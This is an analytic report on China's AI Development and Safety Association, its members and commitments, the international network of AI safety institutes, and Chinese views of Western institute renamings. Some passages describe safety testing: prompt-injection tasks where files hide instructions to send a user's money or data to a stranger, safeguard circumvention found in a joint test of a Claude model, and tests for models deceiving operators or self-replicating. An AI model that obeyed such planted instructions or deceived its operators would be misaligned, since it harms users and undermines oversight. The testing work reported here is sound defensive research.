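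Several groups began to act as if the role of national institute were open, although the plenum had not ordered anyone to create one. Shanghai had an AI safety body by July, and Beijing had one by September. The Beijing body shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the name CnAISDA now uses in Chinese. By then a website was using the same Chinese name, but DigiChina found no person or organization identified on it.

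In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest thought this rivalry was one reason China still had no national institute. Another was pride, since Beijing wanted to lead on AI governance and would be copying a British and American invention. A third was the risk that China might create an institute to join the other countries' network and then not be invited. Elmgren and Guest expected any future Chinese institute to draw on organizations that already did similar work, perhaps by combining them in a consortium. CnAISDA took that form three months later.

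CnAISDA's loose structure is weak evidence of how much the Chinese government prioritizes safety. A government that wanted only a token body might choose a network because it needs little money. But as this history suggests, a government that cared about safety might also choose one, to avoid favoring one powerful institution over others.

### Eight members, with Tsinghua at the center

CnAISDA launched on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* groups the association's eight founding members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-linked think tanks.

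| Member | Type | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact point, and home of most of the leading figures |
| Peking University | University | Research on keeping AI systems in line with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi's employer |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed laboratory | Model evaluations, and meetings between Chinese and Western scientists |
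| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Builds frontier models and tests them |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Led by Yao; helped to organize the launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Government think tank | Tests models and runs the industry's voluntary safety commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Government think tank | Unclear |

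CCID is an unusual member of CnAISDA because it had little previous connection with AI. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides administrative support or represents the "development" half of CnAISDA's name, balancing the members who care most about safety.

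The Beijing and Shanghai safety bodies that had competed for the national role are not on the list. Although the Beijing group did not get that role, its leader, Zeng, is among the experts listed on the association's website.

Four people have done the most to give CnAISDA its standing. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people were creating a species far more powerful than themselves and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises China's cabinet, chaired the Paris launch. A government advisory body under Xue called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control at all times. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, introduced the association to foreign audiences, although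 Singer and colleagues could not find Fu's name on its website.

All four were involved in AI safety before CnAISDA existed, and Yao and Zeng had issued some of the starkest warnings in China, so they probably didn't adopt their concern for the new institute. Their concern is weaker evidence of what the party's leaders think, because the leaders could have chosen them either out of worry about the same dangers or because foreign institutes would be glad to meet them.

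### Official support, but no visible budget

The founders said from the start that they had government support. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the members as acting "under the support of the Chinese government". But no serving official had publicly confirmed that support when Concordia AI covered the launch.

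In July 2025, Huo Fupeng confirmed that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, which Singer and colleagues had already guessed was the association's sponsor. Huo's remark fits that guess but does not settle it, because Huo did not explain what the support consisted of or which department the association answers to.

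Support could mean money, staff, legal authority or only permission. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues noted that CnAISDA lacked dedicated staff and money. It still lacked both that October, when the same three researchers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers. Because the two accounts come from the same researchers, an analyst should count them as one source reporting at two dates. Tsinghua's report on the association's July 2026 event names no director and mentions no staff or funding. Whether CnAISDA had dedicated staff or money by late 2026 is undocumented.

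No known law or government order lets the association inspect a model, demand information from a company or delay a release. The Third Plenum had led many observers to expect a body that would test frontier models inside China, but AI Frontiers calls the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

### Whom the founders were addressing

The founders presented CnAISDA mainly as a voice for China abroad. In Paris, Xue said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with other countries' institutes, and that its purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 statement of China's foreign policy on AI.

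Fu had given a fuller explanation the day before the launch, when someone at another Paris event asked why China had no AI safety institute. According to *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Tsinghua center that Fu leads, Fu answered that China had set up a network equivalent to other countries' institutes. Fu said that many Chinese departments, institutions and companies were already working on AI safety, and that a network would let "everyone" take part and share what they knew. This was a reasonable description of AI safety work in China, but it doesn't explain why the two local safety bodies were left out.

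Fu also announced CnAISDA in an English-language article for the South China Morning Post on February 12. As Singer and colleagues summarize it, Fu admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation while relations between the great powers were tense, but urged those powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks. Fu also defended open-source AI, in which Chinese developers are strong. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models are easier to misuse, but argued that openness also makes problems easier to find.

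That article called on other countries to cooperate but proposed no restrictions on anything China was doing. A rival could reasonably discount it for that reason, although the argument about open models may still be correct.

Part of the audience was Chinese. Weibo, Sohu and other Chinese platforms carried the Paris event live, Tsinghua counted more than 140,000 online viewers, and Chinese state media covered the event extensively. People in China could therefore learn that the government was backing an organization concerned with AI safety, even though the organization's website was in English.

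### One body, several names

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts "development" first. The English name also omits "research" and uses "association" where the Chinese has 网络 (*wangluo*), "network".

Singer and colleagues think the founders may have ordered "safety" and "development" to suit each audience, putting safety first in English for foreigners and development first in Chinese at home. They also suggest that the founders chose "association" because a Chinese "network" would be easy to confuse with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DigiChina finds it unsurprising that a Chinese institution would have both goals, because balancing development and security is a central theme of President Xi Jinping's. The English order might also have helped foreigners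 recognize the new body as an AI safety institute, a comparison the founders made repeatedly.

The founders' inconsistent English usage suggests that the difference between the Chinese and English names was not carefully planned. Tsinghua's English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph. Fu called the body a "network" in English that same week. People trying to hide the word "development" from foreigners would probably not have put it first in an English headline. It looks more as if several offices translated a Chinese name in a hurry and settled on one version later.

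Even if the founders tailored the English name, a rival would learn only that they knew what foreigners wanted to hear. The Chinese title, which puts "development" first, is better evidence of how they describe the body to their own government. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI use the same order when they call for equal emphasis on development and safety, so the order is very weak evidence of how anyone would choose between them.

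### Six proposals that bind nobody

At the launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative in six points. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese.

1. Build a global system for governing AI safety, with the United Nations as the main forum and national institutes sharing their methods. Countries should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
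2. Cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals.
3. Agree scientifically on serious risks and on "red lines" that AI must not cross, and set early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.
4. Share information about safety standards, regulation and research.
5. Cooperate on technical safeguards, with international research networks and expert panels to identify risks.
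6. Help countries with less advanced AI to govern it, for example by giving them places to test models.

The third point is the most relevant to safety priority, and it is weaker in Chinese. The English version has a call for "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese has one only for early warning (预警) about such systems. Once governments agree on a threshold, testers can measure it and everybody can see when a model has crossed it. Without one, officials must decide when to give a warning. The translators may have been trying to make the English clearer, but a foreign negotiator who quoted it to a Chinese official could find that the official had never agreed to thresholds.

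Neither version specifies a threshold, a deadline or a consequence for crossing a red line. The founders "call on", "encourage" and "urge" governments and other organizations to act, but promise almost nothing measurable themselves. The first point is still surprisingly strong for a Chinese body, since a system that can stop dangerous models from spreading could one day restrict China's own open models, but supporting it requires little sacrifice while it remains a proposal.

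In July 2025 CnAISDA's members released a second document, which places more demands on Chinese companies. It updates safety commitments that 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had accepted in December 2024. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, republished the full text with a notice from CAICT, which leads the project. Companies that sign agree to name someone responsible for safety, to have specialists look for weaknesses by attacking their models before each release or update, and to tell the public about the models' limits and risks. The update also commits them to preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it does not define, and to sharing their experience internationally.

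The members describe the commitments as industry "self-regulation", and the commitments include no penalty for companies that break them. CAICT promised to follow up with disclosures and testing. It had collected 43 examples of how companies were putting the commitments into practice, but Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company did.

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. Concordia AI counted five new companies alongside the original 17, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both could be right if CAICT kept the first signatories on its website's list without asking them to accept the new text. A rival therefore cannot safely assume that DeepSeek has promised to guard against high-risk misuse.

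| Document | Who issued it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point initiative (February 2025) | CnAISDA | Nobody |
| Safety commitments (July 2025) | CnAISDA's members, led by CAICT | Companies that sign, with no stated penalty |
| Rules on generative AI (July 2023) | Chinese government | Companies that provide such services, which must assess them mainly for politically sensitive content |

Binding rules therefore exist in China, but they came from the government before CnAISDA existed, and they mostly concern what a chatbot may say.

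### Two conferences in Shanghai

After Paris, CnAISDA did little in public for five months. Its first large event was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference on July 26, 2025, the first main session that China's most important AI conference had devoted explicitly to safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor spoke, as did Huo, Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI for years. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, said that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered the remark notable because CAICT advises the government and helps set standards.

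A year later the association's documented part in the conference was much smaller. On July 18, 2026, it held a closed-door evening discussion for just over 70 people, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao opened it by warning of misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Other speakers presented Tsinghua's safety benchmarks and a scale from Shanghai AI Laboratory for rating how well an organization manages AI safety. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have. Tsinghua's account mentions officials from foreign embassies, but no speaker from the Chinese government.

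An observer who judged CnAISDA by the size of its event would conclude that it had lost standing. But the members may have finished introducing themselves and wanted a quieter meeting for technical work, which is hard to do in a filmed three-hour plenary. The published record does not show which explanation is right.

That year, Xi gave the keynote address in person for the first time and referred to "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but doubts that it proves Chinese leaders worry about the same failures as foreign safety researchers. An analyst who used CnAISDA to measure Chinese concern would have concluded that concern was falling in the same week that Xi spoke more openly about the danger than before.

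Apart from these events, CnAISDA's only documented output in its own name is the initiative and the July 2025 commitments. It has no documented research papers or model evaluations published as an association. Its website still worked in April 2026, when researchers at MIRI, an American nonprofit, consulted it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). After the July 2026 event, Tsinghua wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier AI, but named no program or date.

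### The members do the testing

Several members test models for serious dangers, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest record. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. The partners then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models to see whether any had crossed these lines. The risks included help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, deception of the model's operators, self-replication, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software that the British institute developed.

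This goes further than CnAISDA's initiative, which asks for warning thresholds without setting any. It is also similar enough to the work of British and American testers that they could compare methods with the laboratory. But the laboratory also builds frontier models, so it is judging both its competitors and itself.

CAICT has tested Chinese models since 2024. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the work in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handle computer code. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In another test, the rate of harmful answers from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT did not name that model and keeps most of its results anonymous, so readers can learn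 that some Chinese models have serious weaknesses but usually not which ones, and developers suffer little embarrassment.

In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its test plan. Concordia AI welcomes the change in *AI Safety in China #26* but notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new plan. Companies that take part receive certificates, but participation is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model could stay away.

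Not all of this work should count in CnAISDA's favor, because some of it clearly predates the association. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study, already described safety evaluations at Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT and an industry alliance wrote the original company commitments two months before the Paris launch. In February 2026 the alliance led another set of commitments, on AI agents, which 13 companies signed. Concordia AI's account of the agent commitments does not mention CnAISDA. The association's members would probably have done most of their testing without it.

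A rival should still count the testing as evidence about China, because state-backed organizations are putting money and skilled people into it. CnAISDA's missing budget doesn't mean that China spends nothing on AI safety. Nor should it count as a second bad sign after the choice of a network, because the association had little need for its own testers once the government had decided to leave the work with existing organizations.

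### Whether another state body has the power to test

No member is known to have the authority that would make its tests a constraint on the government or industry. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe a network of laboratories, governance institutes and standards bodies with no single national tester. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a product.

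The Third Plenum's call for supervision has led to changes elsewhere in the state. In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks it monitors under its national emergency plan. Later that year China revised its Cybersecurity Law to include a clause on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reads as a sign of continuing attention.

The most relevant new body is a working group on AI safety within TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards. TC260 announced the group in March 2026, with Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state center that evaluates the security of information technology. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". More than 350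 people attended its second meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). By September, TC260 had produced a third version of its general framework for AI safety, which Concordia AI covered shortly before Xi met President Trump.

This group is probably a better place than CnAISDA to look for Chinese safety policy. Its members include security agencies, and it drafts standards that regulators and companies can use. Zhou and one of the vice-chairs, Wei Kai of CAICT, also appear on CnAISDA's website, so people from CnAISDA now help write standards even though CnAISDA itself has no role in writing them. But writing a standard is different from testing a model against it, and the announced priorities do not include the power to hold back a model's release.

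As of late 2026, public sources document no newer Chinese state body with authority to test frontier models before release. One may exist unannounced, since China's security agencies have no more reason than American ones to disclose what they test. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release. If it does, a regulator or a security ministry may well do the testing, and an observer who watched only CnAISDA would miss it.

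## Which foreign institutes it works with: the international network and China's place outside it

CnAISDA's founders said it would represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. Outsiders can partly check whether those institutes want to talk to it, because the organizers of joint work usually publish lists of participants.

Cooperation is useful evidence because governments give something up to take part. A joint test takes up the time of scarce specialists and shows each partner how the other measures a model and what it cannot yet measure. A government that expected a partner to exploit this knowledge would have good reason to refuse. A list of partners therefore shows most directly whom a government trusts. It shows less directly how much the government fears dangerous AI, since two governments can be equally afraid and still keep their tests from each other.

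### From Seoul to San Francisco

The international network of institutes dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. China attended the summit, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed separate voluntary commitments for developers. But DigiChina notes that China did not join the governments' statement.

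Signing it did not guarantee a place either. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany were potential members because they had signed, but in September the American government confirmed that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. The European Union still represented Italy and Germany.

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose institute was the first chair (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*). In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and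 suggest ways to reduce them.

Some Chinese experts joined sessions in San Francisco, but China had no formal seat. DigiChina reported three explanations that observers gave in private: Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow to create an institute, the organizers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited. TIME's coverage offers some support for the second explanation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". But Schumer did not decide who could join, and there is no public record of China applying or being turned down.

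China's lack of an institute could explain its absence from the network in 2024, but not after CnAISDA launched in February 2025. But founding an institute does not seem to guarantee membership. India announced one in January 2025, and neither country was on the network's list in July 2026.

### What the members do together

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | American part |
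|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One model's general knowledge, hallucinations and command of several languages | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity | Not listed |

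The first was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. NIST reports that small differences in method and the techniques engineers use to optimize a model could both change the results. Under any future agreement between rivals, two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and get different scores, and each may suspect the other of cheating unless they have already worked out a common method.

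The third exercise shows how much labor such a method takes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The part on fraud and leaks had 158 tasks of three kinds:

- Harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. A safe agent refuses.
- Harmless requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A safe agent ignores the instruction and does not abandon the user's task.
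- Requests that are vague or risky by accident, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password. A safe agent leaves the password out or asks the user what to do.

The tools only simulated their effects, so no money moved. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Human annotators then made their own assessments to see how often the automated judges were wrong.

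The participants cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores. They found the tasks fairly easy to translate but had to debate how much of the tools' code to translate. They also had to convert questions written for chatbots into tasks for agents, because few public tests of agents existed. Their report identifies the models only as A, B, C and D, so a rival can learn a good deal about the institutes' methods but not which company's product is unsafe.

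Nine of the ten members took part in the July exercise. The United States did not, and it is also missing from the list of February participants in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry. The February exercise came out three weeks after President Trump took office and almost four months before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name. An observer who waited for the new name would have missed this earlier change. The lists give no reason for the absence, though, and a new administration might have stayed away for a few months while it sorted out its priorities, without having decided anything about AI risk.

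The United States stayed in the network. NIST announced on its website the network's list of key practices for evaluating AI, and the network's first full guide, completed in July 2026, builds on NIST's guidance. This takes less commitment than running tests alongside other countries, but a government that had lost interest would do less.

### Britain and the United States

The American center has kept its closest testing partnership, with the British institute, outside the network's exercises. In November 2024 the two institutes released early findings from a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reports that they examined its biological, cyber and software abilities and found that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Both governments thus published a result that was embarrassing for a leading American company.

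After the American renaming, the next named model that UK AISI and CAISI reported testing together was Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They released their assessment of its hacking abilities on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing its weights. The timing is important because Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, which a developer cannot recall once other people have downloaded them.

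The testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but they cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same attack, two of them in at least six out of ten attempts.

A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that the partnership had shifted from testing its own side's models to testing China's. The public record supports that reading, but the two bodies may still be testing American models together in private. American trust in Britain also had limits. Two months later, the White House interrupted the British institute's access to new models.

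Britain had already begun to look for other partners. In April, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall had named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with on AI security. Other members have also worked in pairs. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data.

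### The network drops "safety" too

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade publication MLex pointed out the dropped word in the title of its report, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. The announcement does not mention that the United States had been the first chair, or say when it gave up that role.

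Ten governments share this name, so it is poor evidence about any one of them. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still used "safety" in the names of their own institutes. They may have accepted a more technical title for the network to make it easier for the United States to stay. If so, the change shows that they valued American membership, and a rival would be wrong to conclude that Canada or Japan cared less about safety.

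The work since then has been technical. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide that the members completed around their July meeting in Seoul. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show the most it can do, and keeping proper records. Alongside it, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. All of this would be useful to a government worried about severe risks, whether or not it is done under the word "safety".

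Before the San Francisco meeting, the network announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. The American share was $3.8 million, according to NIST's breakdown, and most of the rest came from South Korea, Australia and the Knight Foundation, a private charity. Singer and colleagues mistakenly treat the whole sum as an American commitment.

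The $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration has since largely dismantled. Even this amount was for a broader program on responsible AI in countries that received American aid. The money has probably been lost, but that should hardly change how much a rival thinks the United States prioritizes AI safety, because the cuts to USAID went far beyond AI and the research was not about losing control of advanced systems.

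### Testing with Chinese institutions

Singapore has done more than any other member to include Chinese testers in published work. In late 2024 its technology and media regulator, IMDA, organized a red-teaming exercise with partner institutes from nine Asian countries, in which participants tried to make AI models misbehave. China's partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which became a founding member of CnAISDA a few months later.

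The 54 experts who attended in person tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and a smaller version of Llama 3.1, for cultural stereotypes. In half a day they got 1,335 biased answers from the models, 86% of them with a single prompt each. Prompts in regional languages led to 69% of the biased answers, so safeguards may be weaker outside English, although the testers' language skills also affected the figure.

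Stereotypes are a fairly safe subject for rivals to study together, and nobody had to reveal how to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The exercise therefore shows that Chinese and foreign testers can agree on a method, but not that they would share a dangerous result.

A Chinese organization also took part in the next round, though BAAI did not. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) names Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, as the Chinese partner in a 14-country exercise on data leaks. Japan's institute was also a partner, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers. CnAISDA is not listed as a partner or an observer.

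IMDA does not say why the Chinese partner changed, but working with BAAI had become riskier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) put the academy under American export restrictions on March 25, 2025, six weeks after CnAISDA's launch. The bureau said the academy had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes. Anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a license, which officials refuse by default.

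Under the listing, testers can still talk with BAAI and read its published research. But joint testing often involves exchanging unpublished software or technical details, and an American institute would need legal advice before sharing either. The listing also covers some foreign-made products, so partners in Singapore or London have to be careful too.

The restriction would be hard to lift even if the American center wanted to work with BAAI. A committee of several departments can add an organization by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so other departments can keep the listing in force. The listing was a decision about military technology. But because the Commerce Department houses the center and chairs the committee, a Chinese official might see it as the center's own department refusing to cooperate.

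Singer and colleagues describe further obstacles. American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could accidentally improve Chinese models' dangerous abilities, and members of Congress have proposed laws to restrict joint AI research with China. Britain has been freer to make contact, and its institute has approached Chinese organizations, but the two countries have not published a joint test.

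CnAISDA has no documented role in the network. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting lists the same ten members as in 2024. CnAISDA's absence is weak evidence against its sincerity, because an association that badly wanted to cooperate would have faced the same export rules and the same suspicion in Washington.

### China's own organization

That same month, China gained an international forum that it did not need an invitation to join. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and others signed at the end of July (Fudan University,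 2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing.

Safety is one of the organization's aims, but not obviously the main one. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi presents the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning the world's poorer countries. China's stated priorities for the organization's first work are practical cooperation and helping those countries build their AI capabilities. No published plan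 for the organization includes testing frontier models.

China would have good reason to found such a body whether or not it worried about severe risks, because it hosts the headquarters in Shanghai and gains influence over many countries that the testing network left out. The founding is therefore little evidence of how much priority the government gives safety. But Beijing has clearly put its diplomatic effort into this organization. The foreign minister signed the agreement and the president announced the result, while CnAISDA held a closed evening discussion in the same city two days after the signing.

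The new organization could make a Chinese seat in the testing network less likely, since Beijing now has less need of one and Washington may see two competing camps. None of the signatories named in these reports belongs to the network. But members of both groups took part in Singapore's 2026 exercise. Testers from Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, which have all joined the Chinese-led organization, worked on the same problems as Japan's institute, while two other network members observed.

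## What Beijing and Washington have concluded about each other's institutes

Most published interpretations of the American and British changes come from people in those two countries. On the day Britain renamed its institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) called the American change "no accident". Chinese officials may agree, or may not have considered either name. An analyst who claims that dropping "safety" signaled to Beijing that a race had begun is predicting how Chinese officials would interpret the change, and needs evidence from China to test that prediction.

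### Ranking the evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement | The position a government will defend in public | Diplomats may not say what they think | The Foreign Ministry's answer about "super intelligence" |
| State-linked research institute | An argument that officials probably know and tolerate | Institutes disagree, and some write to change official minds | An essay from a security think tank |
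| Individual scholar or former official | What a well-informed person thinks | Foreigners may take a personal view for policy | Fu Ying's remarks in Paris |
| Press report | Private opinions that nobody will state officially | Unnamed speakers, and the writer's own slant | A newsletter's account of Chinese reactions in Paris |
| Silence | Very little, unless the government usually speaks up in such cases | It has many possible causes | The 2025 renamings |

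This order works for establishing what position a government has taken. It is harder to find out what its officials privately believe, and a frank remark to a reporter can reveal more about that than a polished statement, if the reporter heard it correctly.

### One official comment, about a word

The only documented official Chinese comment on an American renaming concerns the term "super intelligence" and does not mention the American center. On September 25, 2026, American officials used the term in place of "artificial intelligence" when they presented the results of President Xi's state visit. A reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. The state broadcaster's report, 赵 (2026), *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, gives the full three-sentence answer. The spokesperson said that the two presidents had discussed AI in depth, that China "attaches importance to the US position and also respects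 the US wording", and that all sides could talk further and seek consensus as the technology developed.

The spokesperson kept using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and did not promise to adopt the new term. Respecting another government's vocabulary is easy just after a friendly summit, so an analyst can learn about the state of relations from the answer, but almost nothing about how Beijing judges American caution. The answer also cannot be a reaction to the center's third name, because President Trump signed the order behind that name three days later.

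Chinese news coverage was just as restrained. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *美方使用“超级智能”一词代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (2026), printed the ministry's answer with two short paragraphs of background. After Trump signed the order, Global Times carried a state television report by 张 (2026), *特朗普签署行政令 美官方将“人工智能”改称为“超级智能”*, that summarized it without criticism. The report repeated the order's reasoning that the most advanced technology can now do more than "artificial intelligence" originally described, but did not mention that the American legal definition still covers quite simple software.

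That omission could mislead people, because 超级智能, like "superintelligence" in English, is also the usual word for a hypothetical superhuman intellect. But nothing in the ministry's answer suggests that Chinese diplomats understood the term that way.

### Chinese views around the time of the 2025 changes

There is no documented official Chinese comment on the British and American institutes dropping "safety" from their names in 2025, though some may exist in Chinese-language journals that foreign analysts rarely read.

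The closest evidence comes from the Paris summit of February 2025, days before the British change and almost four months before the American one. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, collected Chinese participants' impressions of the summit. It reports that the Chinese delegation thought the United States had long tried to isolate China in AI governance, especially by drawing Europe to its side. It describes the Biden-era network of institutes as an effort to standardize testing within the West and so create unofficial rules that excluded China. It did not expect the Trump administration to change direction much.

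The newsletter's account suggests that officials in Beijing associated the American institute with exclusion from the start. If so, the word "safety" had never reassured them, and they had little to lose when it was dropped. Western commentary tends to assume instead that they once saw the institute as a sign of caution and later changed their minds.

Another event that week, Vice President Vance's speech attacking European-style regulation, shocked some Chinese participants, who had assumed that the United States and the European Union agreed on AI safety. Western analysts read the speech as a turn away from safety, while these participants saw a rift between allies. A few wondered whether China and Europe might work together, although most doubted it. This account is one writer's summary of conversations with unnamed people, so it deserves only modest weight, like any press report.

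Fu Ying, the former vice minister who presented CnAISDA to foreigners, said in Paris that China had been following how other countries' institutes developed. Beijing's later silence about the institutes' new names is therefore unlikely to mean that nobody there noticed them. In the account of these remarks on the website China-US Focus, *Fu Ying* (2025), Fu complained that Washington kept trying to block China's technological progress. Fu counted "geopolitical interference" as a third level of concern about AI safety, after the harms of today's applications and the risks of future systems. Someone with these views would see American restrictions on technology as far better evidence of American intentions than the name of a testing office.

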